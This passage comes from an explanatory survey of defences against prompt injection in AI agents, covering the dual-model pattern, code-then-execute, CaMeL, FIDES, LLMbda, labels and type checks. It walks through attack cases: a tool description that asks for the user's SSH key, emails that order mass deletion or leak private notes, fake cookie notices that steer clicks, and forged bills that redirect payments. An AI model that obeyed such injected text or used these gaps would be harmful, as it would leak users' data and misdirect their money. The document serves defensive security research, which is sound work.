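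Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, used Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to work out when software has to take tools away. In the agent Dongol studies, code runs a fixed plan, but a language model that has read untrusted text may insert extra tool calls chosen by the attacker. Dongol compares this agent with an identical one whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if anything it leaks could also be obtained by sending some message to the comparison agent. For example, an assistant that is supposed to send the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting can be secure even if an injected instruction makes it send the calendar, because a genuine request would have revealed the same information.

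Dongol proved that every fixed plan is secure in this sense if, by the first untrusted read, software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could call. An agent that reads an email, then reads a secret, and only then loses its send tool is insecure, because an injected call can send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads is also too late, since the agent's memory may already contain private data. Dongol assumed that each injection causes a single call, that when the model obeys the injection does not depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees the agent's messages but not their exact timing.

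A planner may read untrusted content before any tool runs, because it needs descriptions of the available tools. *SPA* warns that a malicious description can bias the plan at this stage. Dongol models a reported attack in which one tool's description contains an instruction to hand over the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. A developer who installs tools from strangers therefore has to treat the descriptions as untrusted. Developers also have to treat anything a user pastes into the request as untrusted, because the planner reads that too.

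### The dual-model pattern

Withdrawing the send tool early would make the request about the boss fail, because the assistant has to send an email after reading the calendar. The dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, avoids this problem by dividing the work between two models. The planner, which Willison calls the privileged model, receives the user's request and chooses the actions but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools, and Willison assumes that it could go wrong at any moment. A controller written in ordinary code connects the two. It runs the tools, stores the results, and gives the planner only the names of the stored results.

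When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the steps are:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner outputs an action, which is to fetch the latest email and store it as `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name.
4. The planner outputs a second action, which is to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1`.
5. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email and sends the completed prompt to the quarantined model.
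6. The quarantined model returns a summary. The controller stores it as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the summary is ready.
7. The planner outputs a message for the user, made up of a short introduction and the name `$VAR2`.
8. The controller replaces the name with the summary and displays the message.

The planner has directed the whole task without reading the email or the summary. Suppose the email is the one that tells Marvin to delete all of the user's emails. At step 5, the quarantined model may well follow that instruction and output a request to delete them. The controller doesn't act on the request, because it takes actions only from the planner. It stores the text as `$VAR2` and displays it to the user in place of a summary.

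This arrangement prevents the planner from responding to what an email contains, even when the user wants it to. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the output is exactly one of them before passing it on. The planner can then choose one action for a complaint and another for an order, and an injection can only cause it to choose the wrong one.

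Longer outputs are riskier. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a programming agent could read function names from untrusted documentation with little danger if software limited each name to a short length, such as 30 characters. In a post about their paper, Willison wonders whether that is safe and gives the example `run_rm_dash_rf_for_compliance`, which spells out a command for deleting files and, at 29 characters, fits within the limit.

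Some systems use the pattern's name for a looser design that breaks Willison's rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the safety of groups of agents, uses a version in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out long quotations, web addresses from untrusted sources and anything that looks like a command. But an injection that controls the quarantined model can make it ignore those instructions and write a new injection into the summary. Willison warned in 2023 against passing one model's output to another in this way. The looser design may stop many attacks, but it is a probabilistic defence, because no code prevents an attacker's words from reaching the planner.

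Even the strict version does not protect the content of what the system sends. Dongol shows that an injection cannot add tool calls and can only corrupt the quarantined model's answers, but a corrupted answer can be enough to leak private data. In one of Dongol's cases, the plan gives the quarantined model both the user's private notes and an attacker's email, has it write a reply, and sends the reply to the attacker. The injection makes the model quote the notes in its reply, and the planned tool call sends them. CaMeL and FIDES, two later systems, label values so that ordinary code can block such a reply.

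A corrupted summary can also deceive the user. Willison imagines one with instructions to paste a block of encoded text, which contains the user's private data, into a website to get a fun picture of a monkey.

Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because it makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. A single mistake that lets untrusted text through to the planner would undo all the protection. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a small formal language, adds that building the split between the two models into a system's architecture is a rigid choice. The split suits an assistant that summarises, drafts and forwards, since the planner can do those jobs without reading the untrusted text.

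### Code-then-execute

In code-then-execute, the planner writes a complete program that can call tools and quarantined models. CaMeL works this way. The request about the boss becomes three lines, adapted here from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues:

```
events = calendar.read(today)
text = quarantined_model("Format this schedule", events)
email.write(text, "john.doe@company.com")
```

The first line reads the calendar, the second has a quarantined model turn the entries into readable text, and the third sends that text. As in plan-then-execute, a malicious invitation can rewrite the message but cannot add a recipient, because the third line fixes the address.

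A program is more useful than a list of calls when a task needs loops or conditions. For example, it could send one email to each person on a list, or send nothing on days without meetings. People and checking tools can also inspect the whole program before it handles any untrusted text.

Conditions in the program give untrusted content some influence over which steps run. If the program sends the schedule only on days with meetings, an outsider can trigger the email by sending an invitation. Control-flow integrity still holds because the outsider can only choose between paths the program already contains. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) call this outcome manipulation and compare it to altering a value in a running program. By contrast, they compare control-flow hijacking, in which the attacker adds new actions, to running arbitrary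 code on the victim's computer. Outcome manipulation can still be serious, for example if the program approves a software change whenever a quarantined model outputs "yes".

The protection also depends on what the program can do. A program that could run code written by a quarantined model, or hand over to another agent with tools, would bring back the loop the design is meant to replace. Piet and colleagues therefore propose running each program in software that cannot execute new code and that rejects any answer of the wrong type. The type check would reject a sentence where the program expects a number, but it would not detect an incorrect number.

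A program that a model writes in seconds may also have ordinary bugs. For the Airbnb request, Geambasu and colleagues show a short script that searches the inbox for an email from Bob about Airbnb, has a model extract the details and makes the booking. The script assumes the email comes from the right Bob, though a stranger could use the same name. If Bob put the details in a linked document, the script fails because the plan does not include access to it.

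Piet and colleagues examined 860 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites that include a shop, a forum and a map. Six annotators judged whether someone could write a program for each task using only the request and a description of the site's functions. They concluded that a program could cover all 860 tasks, and that 699 (81%) needed no model while the program ran. For example, if a user wants the best headphones under 200 dollars, code can filter the products by price and sort them by rating, so text in a review can't make it buy a 2,000-dollar pair. The other 161 tasks needed a quarantined model for steps such as finding dissatisfied customers from their reviews.

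Piet and colleagues did not run an agent on these tasks and assumed that every website offers a complete and reliable set of functions for programs to call. Current sites fall well short of this. For example, the forum's own programming interface supports only 33% of its 129 tasks. Without such functions, a program has to click on pages, and a click at the same spot might open a product on one page and buy it on another.

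### Giving up the general-purpose agent

Each of these designs rules out some tasks, a loss that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think is worth accepting. A general-purpose agent has powerful tools, such as the ability to run any code, because it is supposed to solve any problem, and it uses those tools while handling text from strangers. The researchers doubt that such an agent can offer reliable security guarantees, so they ask which useful agents developers can secure now. An agent built for one application has a known set of actions and known sources of untrusted text, so its developer can decide in advance how to keep them apart. The designs are deliberately simple, which makes it easier to work out what each one allows. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply them to ten applications and recommend combining several, since no single design is likely to deal with every threat.

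Critics reply that agents are valuable because a user can hand over a job without knowing the steps, and that fixing the steps in advance gives this up. Willison, who admires the work of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, concedes that the trade-off is not popular. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, point to software engineering, where an agent runs a program, sees it fail, forms a theory about the cause and tries something else. Each failure helps determine the next step, so nobody can write the whole plan beforehand. *ActGuard* (2026) calls fixed plans in general brittle because an agent's path depends on feedback it has not yet received.

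Similar requests can differ in whether their steps can be fixed in advance. A program written before the model reads Julia's email can add the email's action items to a to-do list, because every item leads to the same action. It cannot carry out the items, because the email would then determine which actions to run. Piet and colleagues accept that their design does not suit requests of this second kind. They found none among the 860 WebArena tasks, but benchmark tasks tend to be specific requests with results that are easy to check, so this is weak evidence about what people want from agents.

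Letting the planner revise its plan when a step fails, as Del Rosario and colleagues suggest, would restore some flexibility. But if the planner reads the result that caused the failure, an injection in that result can influence the new plan. It would be safer to tell the planner only which step failed, with an error code from a fixed list.

Hu and colleagues relax the separation in a different way. Their system has two nearly identical agents. One reads everything but cannot take privileged actions, and the other takes those actions but sees only trusted content and short hints from the first. Each hint is meant to contain just what the second agent needs for its next step, and software cuts off or blocks any hint above a set length. The design relies on their observation that successful attacks on the strongest models now tend to require long injections. A short hint leaves little room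 for one but could still carry an attack, so the defence is probabilistic.

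## Capabilities and labels: controlling where data may go

A plan that fixes every action in advance can still send data to the wrong place. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) discusses an example from researchers at Google DeepMind. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he asked for at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planner can write the whole plan without seeing the notes: find them, have the quarantined model extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But anyone who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The assistant then follows the plan exactly and emails a private document to a stranger. Willison accepts this as a flaw in the dual-model pattern.

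The attack leaves control-flow integrity intact because it adds no action. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) defines a stronger property that requires both control-flow integrity and a set of policies that software enforces on every tool call. To stop the email to the stranger, a policy needs a record of where the address came from and who may read the document, which labels provide.

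### Labels and the join rule

A label on a piece of data shows how far to trust the data and who may read it. Information-flow control, a technique dating from the 1970s, attaches these labels and checks them before the data goes anywhere.

The simplest labels for trust are T (trusted) and U (untrusted). Researchers write T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to", so trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but not the reverse. When software derives a value from two others, the result gets the join of their labels, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that respects both. Since T ⊔ U = U, text that combines the user's words with a stranger's is untrusted.

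For confidentiality, a label can list the people who may read a value. The join is then the set of people who appear on both lists:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe may read a sales report, while Ben, Chloe and Dev may read a budget. A summary of both documents could reveal part of the budget to Ana or part of the sales report to Dev, so only Ben and Chloe may read it. Joining a third document can shorten the list but never lengthen it. A set of labels ordered this way, with a join for every pair, is usually called a lattice, although the mathematical definition requires slightly more. A system can also pair a trust label with a reader label and join each part separately.

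Tracking labels through a language model is crude because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt influenced the output. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) therefore give a model's output the join of the labels on everything in its prompt. Once an untrusted email enters the prompt, all later output is labelled untrusted, even if the model ignored the email. They mention a less strict method from other researchers, which finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates the response from those alone.

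Code wrapped around each tool assigns the first labels. It labels text from a public web search as public and untrusted. For an email, it can list the sender and recipients as the permitted readers. It can also label parts of the same result differently, for example by marking a sender's address as trusted if the mail server has authenticated it, but the body of the message as untrusted. Some labels depend on facts known only when the tool runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event, whose description may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

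### The trusted-action and permitted-flow policies

Kolluri and colleagues describe two policies that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action policy allows a call only if the model chose it in a trusted context, meaning everything in the model's prompt was trusted. Arguments that matter for safety, such as the recipient of a payment, must be trusted too. The permitted-flow policy allows a call that sends data out only if every recipient may already read that data.

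Both policies work by comparing labels. A tool call carries a label ℓ for the decision to make it and a label ℓᵢ for each argument. A policy sets a limit π for the decision and a limit πᵢ for each argument, and the call passes if ℓ ⊑ π and every ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ. Ordinary code can make these comparisons without judging whether any text looks malicious.

Kolluri and colleagues apply the trusted-action policy to consequential actions in general. A tool that sends data out may pass either policy. Applied to Bob's document, this gives the following results:

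| The assistant sends the document to | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An address the user typed, for someone who cannot yet read the document | Pass | Fail | Allowed |
| Bob's address from the notes, when Bob can already read the document | Fail | Pass | Allowed |
| An attacker's address from the altered notes | Fail | Fail | Blocked |

The first row lets users share files with new people, as they would expect. The second allows an address from an untrusted source because Bob could already read everything he would receive. If the software required both policies, it would block all three calls.

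An injection can still cause a call under the permitted-flow policy, which, as Costa and colleagues note, only limits the call's effect. For example, an attacker might get a misleading message sent to Bob, as long as Bob is allowed to read everything in it.

### CaMeL: a labelled program

CaMeL, the Google DeepMind system, combines code-then-execute with labels. Its name is short for "capabilities for machine learning", but its capabilities are tags on values, which makes them labels in the sense used here. Hardy's capabilities instead give their holder the authority to use a resource. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built an extension of CaMeL, describe two kinds of tag: Sources, which record where a value came from, and Readers, which record who may see it.

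For the request about Bob, the planner might write a program like this one, adapted from a shorter example by Willison:

```
notes = find_notes("last meeting")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes, EmailAddress)
name = quarantined_model("Find the document's name", notes, Text)
document = drive.fetch(name)
email.send(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL handles the request in five steps.

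1. The planner reads the request and the tool descriptions, then writes the program in a restricted version of Python. The designers chose Python because models already write it well, and they left out features such as open-ended loops. The tool descriptions must specify the exact form of each result, as Peters-Gill and colleagues point out, because the planner has to write code for handling results it has not seen.
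2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one operation at a time. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When a tool returns a value, the interpreter tags it with its sources and readers. It also records which values the program derives from which others, so restrictions follow the data.
4. When the program calls the quarantined model, the interpreter requires an answer of the stated type, such as an email address. The answer inherits the tags of the text that the model read.
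5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a short Python function. The function receives the arguments and their tags, and it returns a decision to allow or deny the call, with a reason.

Suppose the user, Bob and Carol can read the notes, but only the user and Bob can read the document. The values then have these tags:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | Notes file | User, Bob, Carol |
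| `address` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `name` | Notes file, through the quarantined model | User, Bob, Carol |
| `document` | Drive, and the notes file through `name` | User, Bob |

At the last line, the tags show that the address came from notes other people can edit. A policy can accept the address if it belongs to one of the document's readers. Otherwise, the policy can refuse the call or ask the user. Policies can be very short. One that Nikolaou and colleagues reproduce lets an agent change the user's bank password only if the new password came from a trusted source.

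Information can also move without being copied. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an outsider if the user's account balance is above some threshold. The email doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL blocks this email because its interpreter applies a condition's label to the actions that depend on that condition. Garby and colleagues found related leaks that CaMeL misses, and note that no theorem supports its label tracking.

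The tags also work only inside the interpreter, so if one CaMeL agent writes a retrieved value into its instructions to another, the second agent's planner treats that value as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by passing such values, with their tags attached, through a separate channel that the planner cannot read.

The design can also protect the user's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than planning, so a small quarantined model on the user's computer could do it. The company that runs the planner would then receive the user's request but not their emails or files.

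### FIDES: planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planner must write a complete program before any tool runs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model can plan one step at a time. FIDES labels the whole conversation and keeps that label at "trusted" for as long as possible.

When the model requests a tool call, FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy and either runs the call or blocks it. If the call runs, FIDES adds to the conversation each field of the result whose label is no more restrictive than the conversation's. It stores any other field in a variable and, as in the dual-model pattern, shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can use in later calls.

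FIDES hides only some fields, so the model can still reason about the rest. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked for a new password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES showed the model the amounts and dates, which were trusted, and hid the descriptions, which the other party to a transaction can write. The model judged a large payment suspicious from its amount alone and changed the password. The trusted-action policy allowed the change because no untrusted text had entered the conversation.

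Some tasks require the model to read what is in a variable. FIDES therefore offers an `inspect` tool, which adds the variable's contents to the conversation. From then on, the conversation also carries the variable's label. If the contents are untrusted, FIDES blocks every later call that requires a trusted context. The model can still summarise what it read for the user, but it can no longer make a payment.

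The model can often avoid this loss by asking a narrower question. Suppose the user wants the assistant to read the latest three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. This is a data-dependent task, because the emails determine whether there should be an event at all. FIDES can do it in five calls:

1. Fetch the emails, whose text goes into a variable.
2. Ask the quarantined model whether any of them requests a meeting, with yes or no as the only possible answers.
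3. Inspect the answer.
4. If it is yes, ask the quarantined model to extract the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. Create the event from that variable.

The yes or no is still untrusted, but it can't carry an instruction, and neither can the fixed categories that Willison allows. FIDES can include an answer's type in the answer's label and rank types by how much information they can carry, from a yes or no, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text, though this is risky when a yes releases money. Costa and colleagues did not use these restricted answers in their AgentDojo tests, so the tests provide no evidence about them.

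Tests by Costa and colleagues show that the policies in FIDES add protection when the model can inspect hidden text. With GPT-4o and one fixed style of attack, the researchers counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none with them on. The 21 succeeded because the model could inspect an untrusted variable and then act on its contents. These counts exclude cases that the researchers judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly. A version that could never inspect variables also allowed no injections, even without policies, but it could not complete tasks that required the model to read the hidden text.

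FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which prevents secret data from moving directly into places where an attacker can see it. It does not prevent an attacker from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of actions. If an agent posts a public message only when a private file mentions a merger, the message reveals the merger. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property deliberately, arguing that preventing such inferences would essentially mean blocking every publicly visible action once an agent might have read a secret.

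### Noninterference and LLMbda

The stronger property is noninterference, which compares two runs of a program. If it holds and the inputs differ only in data labelled secret, someone who sees only the public outputs cannot tell the runs apart. The same property can be applied to trust. In that case, the inputs differ only in untrusted data, such as emails an attacker might write, and the trusted outputs must stay the same. A noninterference theorem covers every possible input, including attacks nobody has thought of.

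Garby and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. The theorem is hard to state partly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so it has to compare probabilities rather than single outputs. It is also hard to state because whether a program stops early or never finishes can depend on a secret. Like most theorems of this kind, theirs allows leaks through whether a program finishes, but no others.

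Let μ(x) and ν(x) be the probabilities that an observer sees result x in the two cases. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because the program may not finish. The theorem guarantees a third set, ω, whose values add up to at most 1, with μ(x) ≤ ω(x) and ν(x) ≤ ω(x) for every x.

Suppose a program prints "ok" with probability 0.7 for one secret and otherwise never finishes. For another secret, it prints "ok" with probability 0.5 and "no" with probability 0.3, and otherwise never finishes. The larger probability is 0.7 for "ok" and 0.3 for "no". These add up to 1, so the theorem permits this difference. It rules out a program that prints "ok" with probability 0.9 for one secret and "no" with probability 0.9 for the other, because ω would have to add up to 1.8.

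Under the theorem, the two sets of probabilities must be identical if the program always finishes. If it might not finish, half the sum of the differences between them must be at most the average probability of not finishing. In the permitted example, both quantities are 0.25.

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built entirely from functions, with operations that send a prompt to a model, receive the response, make a temporary copy of the conversation and clear a conversation. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation, whose label is the join of the labels of everything sent to the model. If a response contains code, LLMbda runs it under the conversation's label. A model that has read an attacker's email can therefore write any program, but the program's results are all untrusted, so a payment tool that requires trusted arguments will reject them.

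A programmer can build the dual-model pattern from these operations. The program copies the conversation, clears the copy, has the model read the untrusted text there, and discards the copy, keeping only the labelled answer. The programmer can therefore reserve this separation for tasks that need it.

One of LLMbda's stricter rules stops a program from sending a message to a public conversation when the decision to send it depends on a secret. Suppose a program tells the model in a public conversation that x is false. If a secret is true, it then tells the model that x is true, and finally it asks for x. LLMbda stops the program when it tries to send the second message. Relabeling the conversation as secret at that point would not prevent the leak, because when the secret is false, the program never sends that message, so the conversation stays public and the answer "false" reveals the secret.

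The proof uses an imaginary version of LLMbda that skips any computation whose label the observer may not see and puts an empty value in its place. Garby and colleagues prove that this version produces each visible result at least as often as the real one, behaves identically on any two inputs that look the same to the observer, and has probabilities that add up to at most 1. Its probabilities can therefore serve as ω for both runs.

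Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs. The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs is itself a Lean function, and they also proved that it matches the language's definition. The guarantee therefore applies to the software that runs the agent and to every program in the language, including programs a model writes partway through a task. The code that contacts the model over the network is outside the verified part, but the noninterference proof holds whatever the model returns. Developers still have to label their data sources correctly and put checks on their tools. The noninterference theorem also treats all data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues list as a limitation.

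### Endorsement

Strict noninterference would prevent an agent from doing some things its user wants, such as paying a bill whose amount appears in an untrusted file. Endorsement, an explicit decision to treat a piece of untrusted data as trusted from then on, can permit such actions. Declassification is the corresponding decision to treat secrets as less confidential. In Kolluri and colleagues' agent, the user can endorse an email before the model reads it. In LLMbda, endorsement is an instruction in the program, so a reviewer can search for every use of it.

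Garby and colleagues describe an agent that sorts an incoming email into one of a few categories and uses the category as the subject of its reply. The category is untrusted because the model derived it from the email, so the email tool would reject it. The program therefore maps the model's answer to an entry in a fixed list and then endorses it as trusted. With eight categories, whoever wrote the email can influence the subject by at most three bits (log₂ 8 = 3) and cannot insert their own text.

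Endorsement changes only the half of the label that concerns trust. A second theorem shows that secrets stay protected whatever the program endorses and whatever an attacker writes in the untrusted data. But the theorem does not prevent a program from endorsing data it shouldn't. If a program endorses the contents of an attacker's file, the attacker's text passes every check for trusted data.

In Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built in LLMbda, the planner decides what to endorse while writing its program, before it sees any outside data. The planner often needs several attempts to write a working program, and an error message from a failed attempt could contain untrusted text. Randori therefore tests each program on made-up accounts, whose data is all safe to trust, and runs it on the real accounts only after it works.

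### Checking a program before it runs

CaMeL checks each tool call just before making it, so an agent may work for an hour before a policy blocks the final step. A check on one call also cannot express a rule about the whole task, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check on the complete program before any tool runs.

CaMeLoT converts the planner's program into a diagram of states and possible transitions. Each condition becomes a fork, and after each pass through a loop the diagram allows either another pass or an exit. Rules are written in temporal logic, which has symbols for "always" and "eventually". For an agent that responds to security alerts, one rule is:

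`AG(call_isolate_host ⇒ request_ir_approval_called)`

AG means "at every point on every path". The rule requires the agent to request approval from the incident-response team before it disconnects a computer from the network. A model checker, a tool that examines every path through the diagram, either confirms that the rule holds or returns a path that breaks it. CaMeLoT describes the faulty path to the planner, which tries to repair the program.

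Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies in this form. The other six depend on facts unavailable in advance, such as who can read a shared file when the agent sends it, so CaMeL still has to check them during the run. The researchers also made seven unsafe versions of a safe plan for handling an alert, each breaking a different rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, and a simplified CaMeL caught one. The comparison shows what temporal rules can express, but the researchers chose most of the rules because CaMeL could not express them. CaMeLoT can also reject a safe program, because its diagram may include paths through a loop that the program would never take.

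Other researchers use the type checkers that many programming languages already have. A type specifies what kind of value an expression produces, and a compiler rejects a program whose types do not fit together. In some languages, types also specify what a piece of code may do. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system built for Scala 3 that uses capabilities much as Hardy described them. Code can open files only if it holds a file-system capability, and a function's type lists the capabilities it uses. A function that uses none is called pure and cannot write to a file or contact a server. *LACUNA* (2026), which relies on the same feature of Scala, notes that generated code therefore cannot use a capability that is unavailable at the point where the system inserts the code.

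TACIT wraps confidential data in a type called `Classified`, which accepts only pure functions. An agent can write code that counts the words in a secret document, but the count stays inside the wrapper. If the agent writes code that tries to send the document to a website, the compiler rejects that code before it runs. When the agent prints a wrapped value, the agent's model sees only asterisks, while the user sees the contents in a separate window. A second, trusted model can summarise the document, and its summary is wrapped as well.

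This design requires less trust in the main model than CaMeL or FIDES does. Odersky and colleagues assume the main model may be working for the attacker, and trust the compiler, the tool library and the second model instead. They tested two models on 120 task-injection pairs and 11 direct requests for secrets. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either agent's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in two of the 131 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The guarantee does not cover wrong answers or leaks through how long a computation takes. If the agent may start other programs, TACIT can limit which ones but not what they do.

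*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) takes a similar approach in Haskell, whose types show whether code can affect anything outside itself. The paper's system, ELBA, was called TypeGuard in an earlier version. A developer who wants a calculator asks the model for a program of type `Int`, a whole number. A user might then ask the calculator to delete the server's files and compute a factorial. If the model writes a program that does both, the compiler rejects it because a program of type `Int` cannot delete anything. ELBA sends the error to the model, which tries again.

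Types can also restrict where data comes from. Zhou and colleagues built ELBA, an agent that compiles bibliographies and may write only entries from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes an entry accepts only values of a special type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The model can sort and filter the entries but cannot make one up. Across 100 tasks, ELBA produced 925 citations, none of them false, while an ordinary agent with web search produced 1,002, of which 19 were false.

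Zhou and colleagues also prove that any property the type system guarantees for ordinary programs still holds when models write parts of the program, provided the compiler checks each part before it runs. For information flow, ELBA uses an existing Haskell library that checks labels while the program runs. When the model reads a web page, its privileges drop to those of the page's source, as David C's rule of thumb recommends.

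In both TACIT and ELBA, a model can read untrusted text and then write new code in response, so neither system has a fixed plan. A fixed plan stops many attacks without relying on labels. Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of AgentDojo's 144 banking pairs, the attack needs an action that no sensible plan for the user's task would contain. TACIT and ELBA have to use types and labels to stop those attacks as well.

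Current models resist ordinary benchmark attacks by themselves, so these attacks no longer show whether ELBA's policies work. All four models that Zhou and colleagues tested resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack suite, even with the policies off. The researchers therefore simulated the worst case by altering ELBA so that any model that read an injection received the attacker's text as its only instruction. Up to 42% of the attacks then succeeded without policies, depending on the model, but with policies on, ELBA resisted all 735 attacks for each model. AgentDojo scored 29 of those 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a fixed web address, but the researchers reviewed each one and found that no data had leaked.

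## What a confined model can still get wrong

Fixed plans limit which actions can run, and labels limit where data can go. Within those limits, a model still supplies values that the software acts on, such as an amount, an account number or a yes-or-no answer. An attacker who controls one of those values can do harm without adding an action or breaking a policy. Some of these failures are software bugs that can be fixed, but others would remain even in bug-free software, because the user has asked for something that no rule about the origin of data can make safe.

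### False values in a valid plan

Suppose a plan reads a bill, has a quarantined model extract the amount, and pays that amount. If text in the bill leads the model to return 900 instead of 90, the plan pays 900, because a type check accepts any number.

The problem is harder for computer-use agents, which read screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the dual-model pattern to these agents. Before it receives any information about the screen, the planner writes a program with a branch for each situation it predicts. While the program runs, a quarantined model that can read images answers questions, such as where a button is or whether a cookie notice is covering the page. The answers determine which branch runs and where the mouse clicks.

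Foerster and colleagues call an attack on the model's answers about the screen branch steering. The attacker can't change the program but can change part of the screen, for example through an advertisement. If the advertisement looks like a cookie notice, the model may report a notice and give the advertisement's position. The program then takes the branch already planned for closing cookie notices, clicks on the advertisement and opens the attacker's site.

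The researchers assume that the attacker knows the task and can roughly predict the plan. This assumption is realistic for routine steps like closing a cookie notice, which appear in nearly every plan for browsing the web. One false answer is enough to misdirect such a step. Steering a plan for a money transfer would be harder, because the attacker would need several false answers that fit together and match that particular plan.

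Labels are little help here. A policy for an email tool can compare the recipient with a list of permitted readers, but a click has only a position, which does not show what the click will do. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out the policies of CaMeL and FIDES and tested two checks that seek a second opinion:

- The first check compares the model's answer with the page's underlying code, which describes each element. It stopped the simplest fake notice because the code still identified the area as an advertisement. It failed when the advertisement's code also described a cookie notice.
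- The second has a different model review the answer against the screenshot and the original instruction. This reviewer struggled to tell fake notices from real ones without getting in the way of ordinary tasks. It also missed advertisements with altered pixels, even at a setting so strict that it raised many false alarms.

Neither check is independent, because the attacker supplies both the picture and the code of the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues expect any defence against false values in computer-use agents to be probabilistic. Better engineering can still limit the damage. A browser that opens only approved sites would block the redirection, and websites with functions for programs to call would give policies meaningful arguments to check. Neither measure would correct the bill for 900, because the software would still need an independent figure to compare it with, such as the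 amount on the original order.

### Requests that hand authority to a document

A user who asks an agent to pay the bill in a file lets whoever wrote the file decide where the money goes. In Randori, the LLMbda agent, a file's contents are untrusted and the payment tool accepts only a trusted recipient. The planner therefore writes a program that extracts the account number from the file and endorses it, which marks it as trusted. If an attacker has replaced the bill, the program endorses the attacker's account number and sends the money there.

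Garby and colleagues call such cases the semantic limit of information-flow defences. Labels record where text came from, and a genuine bill and a forged one come from the same file. Both get the same label and go through the same program, so a rule based on labels alone must accept both or refuse both. Telling them apart requires judging what the text means, which labels were supposed to make unnecessary.

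Restricting endorsement does not remove the limit. Programs can be allowed to endorse only values from a short fixed list, which works for the category of an email but not for the account number on a bill, because a bill can name any account. Garby and colleagues also describe a rule that prevents a program from endorsing the same value twice or endorsing anything derived from an endorsed value. This stops trust from spreading beyond the planner's original decision, but it would block nothing in their banking plans, which endorse each value once, including the attacker's account number. In their view, the endorsement is legitimate because the user chose to rely on the file.

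They also argue that the limit is general because the same failures remained in tests of four independent systems (LLMbda, CaMeL, FIDES and TACIT). The failures overlap less than this suggests. The forged bill explains both of Randori's failures and one of CaMeL's two. CaMeL's other failure and TACIT's only one came from agents that quoted hotel reviews word for word, which AgentDojo's text-matching check counted as successful attacks. The argument about labels is convincing without this evidence.

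Ordinary code can reduce the risk by using information from outside the file. For example, it could pay only accounts that the user has paid before. That would stop most forged bills, but the first bill from a new supplier would still need some other check.

A broader request can undo a planner's isolation altogether. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task with its policies switched off, and attacks succeeded in two runs because the planner had written what they call an interpreter loop. This is a program with a branch for each tool, which lets the file choose among them. It might look like this:

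```
steps = quarantined_model("List the instructions", file, Steps)
for step in steps:
    if step.tool == "send_money":
        send_money(step.recipient, step.amount)
    if step.tool == "update_password":
        update_password(step.new_password)
    # and so on for every other tool
```

The planner never read the file, and the program contained every tool call from the start, so control-flow integrity holds. But it no longer protects anything, because the plan already contains every action an attacker might add. Whoever wrote the file has roughly the power that an injection has over an ordinary agent.

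CaMeL's policies can stop such an attack by refusing untrusted arguments, and a checker could reject any plan in which untrusted text selects the tool. Both would also block harmless instructions in the file, even though the user wanted the agent to follow them. Better engineering can restore isolation here only by refusing at least part of the request.

### Leaks through control flow

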